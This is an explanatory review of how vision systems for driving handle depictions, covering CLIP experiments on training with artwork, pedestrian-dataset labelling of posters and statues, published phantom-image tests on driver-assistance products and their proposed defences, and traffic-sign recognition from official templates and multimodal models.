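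The researchers used 13,000 of the labelled images to train *domain classifiers*, which sort images by style regardless of what they show. They used one to pick out photographs and another to pick out renditions, both adapted from CLIP. They set the thresholds so strictly that 98% of the images each classifier accepted in a validation test were of the right kind, but at those settings the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions. When applied to the full collection, they accepted 28.4% of the images as photographs and 7.9% as renditions. These became LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The remaining 64% went into neither.

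The benchmarks needed cleaning too. In the hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous, and the sample of DomainNet paintings included 101 photographs. The researchers ran the same classifiers over the test sets and kept only the clear cases, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

### Training with and without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, from scratch on several collections of 57 million images each. One was LAION-Natural, and another was a random sample of the deduplicated web collection, including artwork. They made the others by replacing 13 or 16 million of the photographs in LAION-Natural with renditions. Model size and the number of images stayed fixed, so only the content of the training set could explain a difference between the trained models.

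The table shows accuracy on the cleaned tests. The photograph column averages five test sets, and the rendition column averages seven, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the crude doodles of DomainNet-Quickdraw. The estimate for the random sample comes from the classifiers' lower and higher counts of renditions in the web collection.

| Training set | Renditions among its 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
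|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | about 4.5 to 7.9 million | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with renditions swapped in | 13 million | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with more swapped in | 16 million | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.7 points. This is strong evidence that CLIP's success with artwork comes largely from the artwork in its training set.

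Cleaning the tests made the difference easier to see. On the original tests, the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions, because some of the images labeled as renditions were photographs. Cleaning changed the other models' scores by about one point or less.

More photographs did not close the gap when the researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on photographs alone was about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the rendition tests as a model trained on an equally large random sample. It had still learned something, since random guessing among hundreds of classes would be right less than 1% of the time. But its effective robustness on renditions was much closer to that of ordinary networks trained on ImageNet than to that of a normal CLIP model.

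The researchers ran the same check on ImageNet. By the strict count, about 0.4% of its training images are renditions, and removing every image that was not clearly a photograph made no significant difference to the ResNet-50 networks they trained on it. So artwork that the annotators missed probably did not inflate the ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch scores in the previous section.

The experiment therefore supports the view only in part, because variety helped a great deal but size without variety helped little. The model trained with 13 million renditions was about as accurate on renditions as on photographs, although the two groups of tests differ in their classes and difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the gap had closed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues similarly conclude that adding more photographs is unlikely to stop a model from relying on misleading texture cues.

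### How many renditions are enough

The researchers also varied the proportions while keeping the total fixed. When accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renditions were weighted equally, the best mixtures had between one and three photographs for every rendition, whatever the size of the training set. A driving company would give more weight to photographs, because nearly everything its cars must react to is a real object that looks normal, so it would presumably want a smaller share of renditions. The range is uncertain for large training sets, because only 16 million renditions were available and an even mixture therefore could not exceed 32 million images.

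A second experiment is closer to a driving company's situation. The researchers took fixed sets of photographs and added renditions to them in steps. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on artwork. Models apparently learn features from photographs that carry over to drawings once they have also trained on some drawings. The added renditions also raised accuracy on photographs slightly, with quickly diminishing returns.

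Results from the random web sample support the same conclusion. The sample had perhaps half as many clear renditions as the 13-million mixture, but the model trained on it scored within 1.2 points of the model trained on the mixture. Either the first few million renditions provide most of the benefit, or the ambiguous images in the random sample also helped. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect that images with both photographic and drawn elements help considerably, but they did not test this.

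### How far the result extends

ViT-B/32 is a small model by current standards, and 57 million images is a small training set. CLIP models in common use are trained on 400 million images or more, and the researchers built their domain classifiers on one trained on about 2 billion. They expect their conclusion to hold at those sizes because the ratio stayed at about 0.4 as the training sets grew. But the sets grew less than fourfold, from 16 million to 57 million images, and 2 billion is about 35 times 57 million. A much larger model trained on far more photographs might still learn to recognize drawings from those alone.

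Two flaws bias the comparison in opposite directions. A few renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural because the classifiers were imperfect, and without them the score of 17.8% might have been even lower. The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each collection. If some classes are common in drawings and rare in photographs, part of the gain from adding renditions came from extra examples of those objects rather than from the style.

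The labelling rules also affect how the result applies to roads. Signs with a human symbol, such as a walking signal, counted as natural, so the "photographs only" model could learn from pictograms of people. A cartoon on a plain wall counted as a rendition, which makes the result relevant to murals. A sculpture with real objects around it counted as ambiguous, and the strict classifiers were meant to keep such images out of both collections, so the experiment provides little evidence about statues in streets.

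CLIP is also a classifier, while EVA and GLIP-L are detectors. The experiment makes it more likely that the detectors' lead on COCO-O comes from artwork in their training data, but measuring that would require retraining them without that artwork.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Few developers train a large model from scratch. They often *fine-tune* a pretrained model instead, continuing its training on a smaller dataset suited to the task. A driving company might use its own road footage. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning can make up for what pretraining missed.

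Teterwak and colleagues studied methods for *domain generalisation*, in which a model is fine-tuned on some kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and tested on a kind it was not fine-tuned on. The methods' scores had risen sharply, but the pretrained models they started from had also improved sharply. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared two possible predictors of whether a fine-tuned model would label a test image correctly.

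The first predictor was the test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, which predicted accuracy only weakly. The second, the *alignment score*, predicted it much better. This score is the cosine similarity between the image and the text of its correct label, measured before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, almost all images with low alignment scores were classified incorrectly, and almost all those with high scores were classified correctly.

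The researchers then split five standard benchmarks into images the pretrained model had learned well and images it had not. Recent methods did extremely well on the first group, sometimes better than a model trained directly on the held-back kind of image. Every method they tested did poorly on the second group, and recent ones did no better than older ones.

CLIP outputs the label with the highest similarity, so a high alignment score for the correct label nearly amounts to a correct classification before any fine-tuning. This makes the score's predictive power less surprising. The finding that fine-tuning rarely helped with low-scoring images is more useful. If a pretrained model can't recognise a person in a mascot costume, fine-tuning it on ordinary traffic may well not fix that.

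The first predictor's weak performance is compatible with the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A drawing of a bus can closely match a training image whose caption never mentions a bus, and that image teaches the model little about the label. Having many drawings with useful captions matters more than having one close match. Teterwak and colleagues accept that domain contamination has a substantial effect, and their score does not account for how a model came to recognise an image.

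### When it matters why a model is robust

Adding examples to the training set is a good way to fix a known weakness, such as a failure to recognise cartoon buses. A model that was simply trained on many cartoons does as well on the styles in that set as one that has learned what cartoons are, so a developer may not care which kind a car uses. Their performance differs on styles missing from the training set, such as a new film character's costume or a warning figure that a school has built from painted boards.

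The drop from about 40% to 18% in the CLIP experiment probably overstates the loss to expect in that situation, because the weaker model lacked nearly all artwork. A model trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches may cope reasonably well with embroidery. Developers could check by removing one style at a time from the training set and testing the model on it. This would measure how well the model handles unfamiliar styles. A high score on COCO-O after training on web images is weaker evidence of that ability, because the training images may have included most of the benchmark's styles.

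The labels on the added images matter as much as their number. Training a detector on cartoons labelled only "person" could make it falsely detect more people on billboards, whereas the captions used to train CLIP can at least indicate that an image is a drawing.

The total number of miles or images in a driving company's training data is therefore a poor indicator of how its cars will handle renditions. The number of renditions of people, vehicles and signs, their range of styles, and their labels would be more informative. Road footage includes murals, statues and advertisements, but they usually fill a small part of an otherwise photographic scene. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set many such mixed images aside as ambiguous, so neither the 17.8% nor the 40.8% describes a model trained on street footage. A company that starts from a web-pretrained model would also inherit whatever that model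 learned from artwork.

Computer-generated scenes could supply styles that the footage lacks, since a developer can request a hundred versions of a hand-painted stop sign. But a generator trained mainly on ordinary road footage might produce few convincing ones. The CLIP experiment used renditions from the web, so it does not show whether generated ones would work as well. Style transfer is a rough comparison, because it also makes artwork from photographs. Faster R-CNN trained with it scored about a third as high as EVA on COCO-O.

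## The view that a car should recognise a picture and then disregard it

The third view is that the perception system should also judge whether each object it finds is real or a likeness, and pass on only the real ones as signs or road users. Training on more artwork can help a detector find people painted on walls and printed on buses, but the car must then disregard them.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues argue that detectors mistake pictures for real objects because developers train them to find objects but not to distinguish real ones from fakes. If they are right, developers would first have to label the objects in the training data as real or fake.

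### How annotators label pictures of people

Three image collections for pedestrian detection have explicit rules about likenesses. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) asked annotators to search each street image for "fake humans", such as statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and to mark them as *ignore regions*, where detections count neither for nor against a detector. *WiderPerson* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had annotators mark fake humans in much the same way. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) puts depictions and reflections in a separate class.

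| Dataset | Source of images | Images | People | Ignore regions | Depicted people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | car camera, 27 cities | 5,000 | 35,016 | 13,172 | ignore region |
| WiderPerson | web searches | 13,382 | 386,353 | 13,433 | ignore region |
| EuroCity Persons | car camera, 31 cities | about 47,300 | about 238,200 | about 95,500 | separate class |

These totals don't show how common likenesses are on the road. The CityPersons paper does not report how many of its ignore regions contain likenesses, and the EuroCity paper does not report how many depictions its annotators marked. WiderPerson may come closest to a count because it labels crowds separately, while other datasets often put them in ignore regions. It has about one ignore region per image, but its images come from searches for things like marathons and group photos.

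An ignore region affects both training and scoring. A detector learns from boxes around people and from patches of background. The CityPersons software takes no background patches from ignore regions, so the detector gets no examples that teach it that a statue is not a person. In scoring, putting a box on every statue does not lower its score. Suppose 100 test images contain 20 posters and statues, and one detector boxes all 20 while an otherwise identical one boxes none. The two get the same score under the CityPersons rules, but under the EuroCity rules the first has 0.2 more false positives per image, a large difference on a scale that runs from 0.01 to 1.

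Ignore regions help with training. On Caltech, an older pedestrian benchmark, Zhang and colleagues lowered the average miss rate from 12.7% to 11.4% by keeping their detector from treating these regions as background. Braun and colleagues found a similar drop on EuroCity, from 10.9% to 9.4%. But neither result is evidence for ignoring posters. The EuroCity regions do not include depictions, and the Caltech regions cover crowds and cases where the annotator could not tell whether a person was present, which is seldom a problem with posters.

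Still, one reason to keep posters out of the background examples is that a detector that learned to reject photographs of pedestrians might also reject real people, who look almost the same. A developer could let the detector draw boxes around both and leave a later stage of the software to tell them apart. But a benchmark that ignores posters can't test whether that later stage works.

### How often detectors fall for depictions

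EuroCity Persons has a separate class for depictions and reflections, so Braun and colleagues could count detections on them as errors and study them. They examined a version of Faster R-CNN at a threshold that allowed 0.3 false positives per image. Clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things it confused with pedestrians. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019), a review of the field, similarly lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements.

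When Braun and colleagues raised the detector's confidence threshold, the total number of false positives fell, but the share that came from depictions and reflections grew. The detector evidently gave these higher confidence scores than most of its other mistakes. The researchers plot this share but give no figures for it in the text.

Braun and colleagues' camera recorded 20 frames a second, so 0.3 false positives per image would mean about six false detections every second, too many for any car to brake for. They note that driver-assistance systems can work acceptably if they find about 90% of pedestrians, as long as false alarms are close to zero. Production cars reach that level by checking detections in other ways and by giving more weight to nearby objects, which detectors handle better.

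The researchers suggest training detectors on depictions and reflections as extra classes. They did not test this, but they did test an extra class for cyclists and other riders. When boxes on riders counted as errors, a detector trained only on pedestrians had an average miss rate of 11.0%, and adding the rider class lowered it to 10.3%. Posters are probably harder, because a bicycle shows that a person is a rider, while a photograph of a pedestrian may contain no similar clue that it is a photograph.

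Mislabelling lookalikes harms a detector. Braun and colleagues took the most confident false positives of a partly trained detector, equal in number to 10% of the pedestrians in the training set, and labelled them as people. Training a detector with these labels raised its miss rate by 3.3 points. Adding twice as many false boxes at random places had no effect. Labelling posters as pedestrians may therefore do more damage than careless mistakes elsewhere.

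These three datasets date from 2017 to 2019, and newer ones may have different rules. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 datasets and found that inconsistent or insufficient annotation was a recurring problem. They sort the things that need a driver's attention into eleven categories, none of which is for likenesses that a car should recognise and disregard.

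### Tests on commercial driver-assistance systems

In work published in 2020, Nassi and colleagues tested how two commercial products responded to *phantoms*, their word for flat images of objects shown by a projector or on a screen. The products were the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO, the driver-assistance camera that accepted signs projected on to leaves.

On a closed road, researchers projected a pedestrian onto the surface in front of a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 mph, and the car braked to 14 mph. In another test, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped for a stop sign that appeared in an advertisement on a 42-inch television, which served as a billboard in a closed campus road. The researchers' accounts differ on whether the sign appeared for 125 or 500 milliseconds. A Mobileye device, which warns the driver but does not control the car, gave false notifications.

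One experiment measured how often the Tesla recognised stop signs projected onto a white screen two metres in front of it. The car recognised every sign that stayed visible for more than 416 milliseconds. The short distance and blank background made recognition easy, but a printed billboard may be in view for many seconds as a car approaches, long enough to cause the same error. The braking tests showed that the car could react this way but did not measure how often it would.

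The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a projected pedestrian because it has no body. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to what the camera detects even when the other sensors detect nothing. This is an outsider's guess about Tesla's software, but such a policy would explain why the extra sensors did not prevent the braking.

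*bAdvertisement* extended the work to print, using only the Mobileye device. The researchers first projected traffic signs in the wrong colours, and the device accepted all of them. They then fixed a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car and followed it around a closed car park. The device read two of the winning numbers as speed limits of 30 and 50 km/h. The researchers had altered one number to produce the 30, but the 50 was in the original advertisement, so an ordinary advertisement can cause the error without an attacker. The paper gives no success rates, and no car changed speed because the device only informs the driver.

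The researchers worry less about people in bus advertisements, reasoning that a car has to slow down for the bus anyway. That is true when the bus is directly ahead. If the bus is parked at the kerb, a car can normally pass it, and a printed pedestrian next to the lane could make the car stop for no reason.

### Images of vehicles on the road surface

*PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) comes from a different group, despite its name. Shuvo and Hossain tested pictures of vehicles, placed on the road surface, that look solid to an approaching car's camera. They tried four detectors at speeds from 20 to 50 mph, entirely in the CARLA driving simulator.

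The pictures began to fool the detectors at less than 10 metres. By 7 metres, the success rate had reached 100% at every speed. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 metres, the success rate was about 71% against Faster R-CNN, 54% against SSD, 52% against YOLOv5 and 27% against RetinaNet. Shuvo and Hossain attribute RetinaNet's low figure to its weaker detection in general. Rain reduced the average against Faster R-CNN to 56%, and darkness reduced it to 63%.

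They also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced YOLOv5 and found that these were the wheels and the rear edge of the vehicle. This fits the finding of Burgert and colleagues that many networks depend on the local shape of an object's parts.

Shuvo and Hossain tested camera detectors in a simulator, not a complete driving system, lidar or radar. The illusion works only at close range, so the camera would have shown an empty road until about half a second before the car reached the picture. Software that tracks objects over time could treat a vehicle that appears suddenly as suspect, although the researchers warn that such filtering fails during abrupt manoeuvres. The software would also have to avoid filtering out a child who runs out from between parked cars just as suddenly.

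### Depth

Depth is the most direct evidence that a picture is a picture. Lidar pulses that hit a poster all return from one flat surface, while those that hit a pedestrian return from a body with space behind it. Two cameras mounted side by side can also measure depth, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

shift in pixels = *f* × *B* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the object. Suppose that *f* is 2,000 and *B* is 0.3 metres. A person 50 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels. A wall two metres behind the person shifts by about 0.46 pixels less, which good software may be able to measure. But across a body 30 centimetres deep, the shift changes by only 0.07 pixels. At that range, stereo cameras have to rely on the gap between the person and the background, and someone leaning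 against a wall leaves hardly any gap.

Radar adds less, because it gives a coarser idea of shape and a solid billboard also returns an echo.

Depth does not distinguish a person from a statue or mannequin of roughly the same shape. It also has limited use for signs, because a real sign is nearly flat, like a picture of one. Lidar may still show whether a sign is a separate plate or part of a larger surface, such as a billboard. *bAdvertisement* proposes such sensors as a defence, but notes that a solid counterfeit sign would still get past them.

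### Size and height above the road

Real pedestrians usually stand on the ground and are of plausible height, and Braun and colleagues recommend checking both. On flat ground, one camera is enough. If the camera is *c* metres above the road, and a figure is *h* pixels tall with its feet *y* pixels below the horizon, then

height = *c* × *h* / *y*

For example, a camera with the same focal length of 2,000 pixels might be mounted 1.5 metres above the road. A real person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away appears 170 pixels tall, with feet 150 pixels below the horizon, and the formula correctly gives a height of 1.7 metres. A figure 1.2 metres tall on the side of a bus at the same distance, with its feet one metre above the road, appears 120 pixels tall, with its feet only 50 pixels below the horizon. The formula gives a height of 3.6 metres, which is good reason to doubt that the figure is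 a pedestrian.

A life-size figure on a poster that reaches the pavement would pass this check, and so would a statue without a plinth. Mistaking a real person for a picture or statue is more dangerous. Someone on a ladder, on steps or on a road that rises ahead of the car can also appear to have an impossible height, and a car that relied on this check alone might disregard them.

### Motion and surroundings

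Tracking a detection from frame to frame removes some false positives. Many false positives come from structures at different distances that happen to line up, and these disappear as the car moves. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which tracking removed up to 37% of false positives. *Vulnerable road user detection* makes the same point about reflections, which may be present in one frame and gone in the next. A poster, however, looks like a person in every frame. The car can't rely on movement to tell the two apart either, since real people stand still at the kerb and a figure printed on a bus moves with the bus.

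The surroundings give better evidence about posters. A poster may have a frame, lettering or a shop window around it, while an official sign usually stands on a post at the roadside. Braun and colleagues argue that networks therefore need to make more use of the whole scene. But a pedestrian walking past a billboard has the same surroundings as the person printed on it, and a flagger's paddle is a real sign that lacks the surroundings of an ordinary one.

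### Records of signs and statues

*bAdvertisement* suggests that cars could share a database of sign locations. It also proposes printing machine-readable codes on official signs and having cars ignore every sign without one. Both would help with billboards, but a strict version of either would make a car drive past a plywood stop sign at roadworks. The database would also need an internet connection, and attackers could feed it false reports or give the car a false position.

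Records may suit statues better, because a bronze figure stays in one place for years and its depth and size do not distinguish it from a person. The record should only make the car less likely to treat the figure as a person, because people also sit on plinths and pose next to statues.

### A camera-based check for projected signs

Nassi and colleagues combined several of these cues in GhostBusters, software that uses only the camera to check signs after a detector has found them. The first of four small networks checks whether the surroundings suit a sign, with the sign itself blanked out. The second examines the sign's surface, where leaves or bricks may show through, and the third examines its brightness. The fourth uses *optical flow*, the movement of each part of the picture between frames, as evidence of depth. A final network combines their results and labels the sign real or fake.

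To train GhostBusters, the researchers filmed real signs on city streets at night and phantoms they had projected on to nine surfaces. They then tested it on 5,108 images held back from training. It detected 99.4% of the phantoms at a setting that avoided rejecting any real signs, while a single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. Phantoms fooled seven sign detectors between 81% and 99.7% of the time, and adding GhostBusters reduced this to below 1% on average. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

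The absence of false rejections is encouraging, but the true rate may not be zero. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If all 5,108 images had shown real signs, that limit would be about one false rejection in 1,700 signs. The actual limit is higher, because many of the images showed phantoms and images from the same drives are not fully independent.

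Printed billboards would be a harder test because they lack two flaws of projected signs, which are unusually bright at night and take on the texture of whatever is behind them. Optical flow helps little when the real sign is flat too, so the system would have to rely mainly on the surroundings. The researchers trained the network to judge surroundings using pictures of places where signs stood and of road scenes without signs. It may therefore have learned where permanent signs usually stand, which would make it more likely to reject a temporary sign in an unusual place. The researchers also trained the system only on signs, so its accuracy does not carry over to people on posters or to statues.

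### Cameras alone or several sensors

Supporters of camera-only designs can cite GhostBusters as evidence that a camera can detect a fake on its own. A car also needs cameras to read signs, whatever other sensors it has. Shuvo and Hossain say many manufacturers rely on cameras because lidar is expensive and combining sensors is difficult, requiring calibration and extra computing.

The argument for using several sensors is that they fail in different ways. A picture of a car on the road can fool a camera because it reproduces what the camera would record from a real car, but it doesn't reproduce the shape that lidar would measure. Shuvo and Hossain accept that lidar or radar could expose their pictures by checking the geometry, but they tested neither.

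A second sensor helps only if the car acts on what it finds, and that is risky when the camera reports a person. In the earlier braking example, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real person is above about 0.1%. Lidar changes that probability as follows:

odds after a flat reading = odds before × P(flat reading | person) / P(flat reading | poster)

Suppose that a figure is equally likely to be a person or a poster, and that lidar gives a flat reading for nearly every poster. If it also gives a flat reading for 1 in 100 real people, perhaps because few pulses reach a distant figure, the probability of a person after a flat reading is still about 1%, so the car should brake. The car can disregard the figure only if lidar gives a flat reading for fewer than about 1 in 1,000 real people. Repeated readings as the car gets closer would help, unless they all fail for the same reason.

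This helps explain the "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi and colleagues suspected. If a radar often misses pedestrians, its failure to detect one would be a poor reason to overrule the camera. Lidar that reliably measures shape at braking distance would provide a much better reason, which should give multi-sensor cars an advantage with flat posters and road paintings. The advantage is smaller for signs on billboards, where camera-only and multi-sensor cars both rely heavily on the surroundings, and smaller still for statues.

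The size of that advantage is unclear. Shuvo and Hossain's 2025 results are for cameras alone, and the older Tesla tests involved radar but not lidar. Company descriptions from 2025 and 2026, such as Waymo's, list the sensors a car carries, but such a list doesn't show how often the car makes errors. A fair comparison would put the same posters, statues and motionless people in front of both kinds of car and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.

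## Recognising traffic signs from standard drawings and in hand-made versions

A vision system can use depth and size to tell a poster of a pedestrian from a real one, because a real pedestrian is not flat. A real traffic sign, however, is itself a flat graphic, which a manufacturer prints from an official drawing, or *template*. An advertiser who copies a stop sign from the same template gets almost the same image as the real sign. A stop sign painted by hand on plywood matches the template less closely, since the octagon may be lopsided and the letters uneven. The system can therefore probably recognise the billboard copy more easily, even though only the plywood sign is meant to direct traffic.

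Signs also need more specific labels than people do. A vision system can label anyone in the road "person", but a 30 sign and a 40 sign differ by one digit, and an extra arrow can change which lanes may turn. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, needed 454 classes for their worldwide collection, TS-1M, which includes many older datasets, among them the others in this table.

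| Dataset | Region | Year | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, the German benchmark | Germany | 2013 | 43 | 51,839 |
| BelgiumTS | Belgium | 2014 | 62 | 7,125 |
| TT100K | China | 2016 | 127 | 30,000 |
| RTSD | Russia | 2016 | 106 | 105,509 |
| MTSD | worldwide | 2020 | 313 | 206,388 |
| TS-1M | worldwide | 2026 | 454 | 1,267,558 |

The TS-1M total includes altered copies of images, which enlarged the collection by about 30%.

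### Training a detector on drawings

The models in the earlier sections learned from photographs and then failed on drawings. Sign researchers often work on the reverse problem, which is much easier. They start from the official drawings and try to recognise photographed signs.

Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images*, trained a detector without any labelled photographs of traffic signs. They took photographs from COCO and removed those labelled as containing vehicles, traffic lights, stop signs and similar objects, which left 58,078 images. They did this because an unlabelled sign in the background would have trained the detector to ignore signs. Their software then pasted sign templates on to these images. It tilted and resized each template, matched its brightness to the surroundings, added noise, softened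 the edges and blurred the result. Nobody had to draw boxes by hand, because the position of each pasted sign was already known.

On large datasets, a Faster R-CNN trained on pasted templates almost matched one trained on real road images. On a smaller dataset, it was 12.25% more accurate. For two of the datasets, a detector needed tens of thousands of real images to match the one trained on templates.

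The method works because a photograph of an official sign is roughly the template seen at an angle, in particular lighting and slightly out of focus, and software can imitate all of these effects. Tabelini and colleagues did not imitate a painter's mistakes, which engineers could try to do by bending the outlines and replacing the lettering before pasting the templates.

### Describing each drawing in words

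Large multimodal models, which accept both images and text, can work from the templates without further training. *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first crops the sign from the road image. OpenAI's GPT-4V or GPT-4o also writes one sentence about each template, describing its shape, colour and composition. GPT-4o described the German stop sign as "an octagonal, red sign with the word 'STOP' in white capital letters". These descriptions leave out the lighting and camera angle that make a photograph look different from its template. The model then receives the cropped photograph and the descriptions of all the classes, and picks a class.

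The same group added two steps in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024). Before choosing, the model describes the whole road scene and lists ten candidate classes for the sign. It also receives notes on how a sign differs from others that experts consider easy to confuse with it. The table shows the share of signs that GPT-4o named correctly with its first answer.

| Test signs | First study: photograph only | First study: with template descriptions | Second study: photograph only | Second study: full method |
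|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| Belgian | 79% | 91% | 83% | 88% |
| Chinese | not tested | not tested | 74% | 97% |
| Sapporo, Japan | 46% | 82% | 57% | 89% |
| Yokohama, Japan | 65% | 93% | 49% | 85% |

The German and Belgian images show only the sign, so the second study left out the scene description for them.

The descriptions helped most with the Japanese signs. Gan and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have been trained on the public German and Belgian benchmarks, whereas the Japanese images were private. The Japanese results are therefore better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar images. Most of the improvement came from the template descriptions, which alone raised accuracy on the Sapporo images from 57% to 86%. The other two steps added only three points.

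The test sets were small, however. The first study tested on 100 German, 125 Belgian, 68 Sapporo and 33 Yokohama images. With 31 of 33 signs correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%, so the lower Yokohama score in the second study doesn't show that the longer method is worse. All the images were taken in sunny weather.

The method depends on accurate descriptions. In one case, GPT-4o described a Japanese sign's arrow pointing straight ahead but not the one pointing left, and the model then chose the wrong class. The researchers had to correct the description using expert knowledge.

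### Matching photographs to an official catalogue

*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) uses templates of the 303 regulatory signs in Ohio's traffic manual as a searchable catalogue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describes each template, using placeholders for details that vary, such as "a two-digit number" for the 50 on a 50 mph sign. Another model turns each description into an embedding. For each new photograph, Gemini describes the sign, the software retrieves the five templates with the closest embeddings, and a language model chooses among them.

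When the researchers tested the system on the template drawings themselves, it named 95.58% correctly. On 181 photographed signs from 72 miles of Ohio roads, its accuracy was 82.45%. The right template was among the five candidates for 96.45% of these signs, so most errors came from choosing between similar signs.

Without the catalogue, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 identified fewer than 10% of the 303 drawings. GPT-4o did far better on the German signs without descriptions, but it had only 43 classes to choose from. A model may well interpret a sign correctly and still be unable to pick its exact entry in a catalogue of 303.

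Speed is a problem for both approaches. Gan and colleagues report that their fastest version takes 1.2 seconds per sign, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 24 metres. Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 3.99 seconds, or about 80 metres at that speed, and recommend their system for processing recordings after a drive.

### From CLIP to models of 2025 and 2026

CLIP recognised traffic signs poorly. Without training on signs, it correctly classified 16% of the German test images in Gan and colleagues' first study and 24% in the second, which used a different random sample. A specialised network trained on photographs from the German benchmark had already reached 99.66%. CLIP could recognise a bus in many artistic styles because its training data included captioned artwork, but that data did not train it to name dozens of similar signs.

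Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness with their 454 sign classes. Without training on signs, CLIP classified 6.6% of them correctly, and descriptions of each sign's rules and typical setting raised this only to 9.7%. The same descriptions raised the accuracy of LLaVA, a multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters, from 10.6% to 17.2%. After fine-tuning on TS-1M with these descriptions, CLIP reached 95.8% and LLaVA 97.0%.

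The wording used in testing has to match the wording used in training, though. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on class names alone scored 95.5%, but fell to 67.4% when the researchers added rule and setting descriptions at test time. Extra text that helps a general chat model can therefore lower the score of a fine-tuned one.

Once trained, small networks come close to the large models on ordinary signs. MobileNetV3, with 2.5 million parameters, scored 92.7% on TS-1M, compared with 95.3% for CLIP, which has about 150 million. CLIP's lead was wider on unusual signs and small images. On classes with fewer than 40 test images, which also had few training images, CLIP scored 92.9% and MobileNetV3 80.9%. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, CLIP scored 93.1% and MobileNetV3 87.9%. A developer who expects unusual signs has some reason to prefer the larger model, or to use it to train the smaller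 one.

Signs with several arrows or blocks of text remain difficult. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) shows examples in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large open models misread or miscounted arrows, or assigned a U-turn ban to the wrong lane. The researchers trained smaller models to break each sign into parts by function, such as giving directions, assigning lanes or warning of roadworks. Training on only 726 signs improved the results considerably. Learning the parts could help with temporary signs, which may combine familiar elements in new ways. The comparison models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

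### When a country redraws its signs

Countries draw the same sign differently, so comparing their designs can partly substitute for testing hand-made signs. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, compared three sets of pictograms for 24 signs: the current Austrian set, the German set and a proposed Austrian redesign meant to be easier for people to read. They took 14 photographs of signs beside Austrian motorways and used software to replace the pictogram in each. They then added the same blur, noise or rain to all three versions, so the images differed only in the pictogram. They trained 108 networks, each on images of a single design.

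The networks did poorly on designs missing from their training data, although a driver who knows the Austrian version of a sign would usually understand the German one at once. The networks' poor performance fits the view that they rely on local shape, because the pictograms differed in small contours while the surface of the sign stayed the same.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a modern car, because Maletzky and colleagues deliberately used small, degraded images to bring out differences, and a production system trains on signs from more than one country. When Zhao and colleagues trained on many countries and held back every image from the region they were testing, ResNet-50 still averaged 89.0% and CLIP 93.5% across ten test sets. This further supports the view that varied training data matters, since a network that has seen many ways of drawing a pedestrian crossing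 may cope with a new one.

### Hand-painted signs

Published tests on hand-painted or improvised traffic signs are hard to find, and none of the studies above includes any. COCO-O contains sketched stop signs but has no separate score for them. The closest evidence here on worn signs is two examples from Gan and colleagues, a parking sign whose background had changed colour and a no-overtaking sign partly hidden by leaves. The GPT-4o version of their method identified both correctly, while versions built on two smaller models got both wrong.

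The template results give some reason for optimism about hand-made signs. A plywood octagon with red paint and white capitals fits GPT-4o's description of a stop sign, even if the letters are crooked. A model that compares a sign with a verbal description should tolerate such flaws better than a network that compares contours. But if a crew had no red paint and wrote STOP in black on bare wood, only the word would match the description.

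The Austrian experiment suggests that an amateur's version of a sign might confuse a network, as a professional redesign can. Stop signs may be less vulnerable than most because they have a distinctive outline and no pictogram. A hand-painted speed limit or lane closure sign would probably be harder to recognise.

None of this gives an accuracy figure for hand-made signs. The 82.45% from Ohio, for instance, is for official signs that had weathered ordinary road conditions, and accuracy on plywood signs could be much lower.

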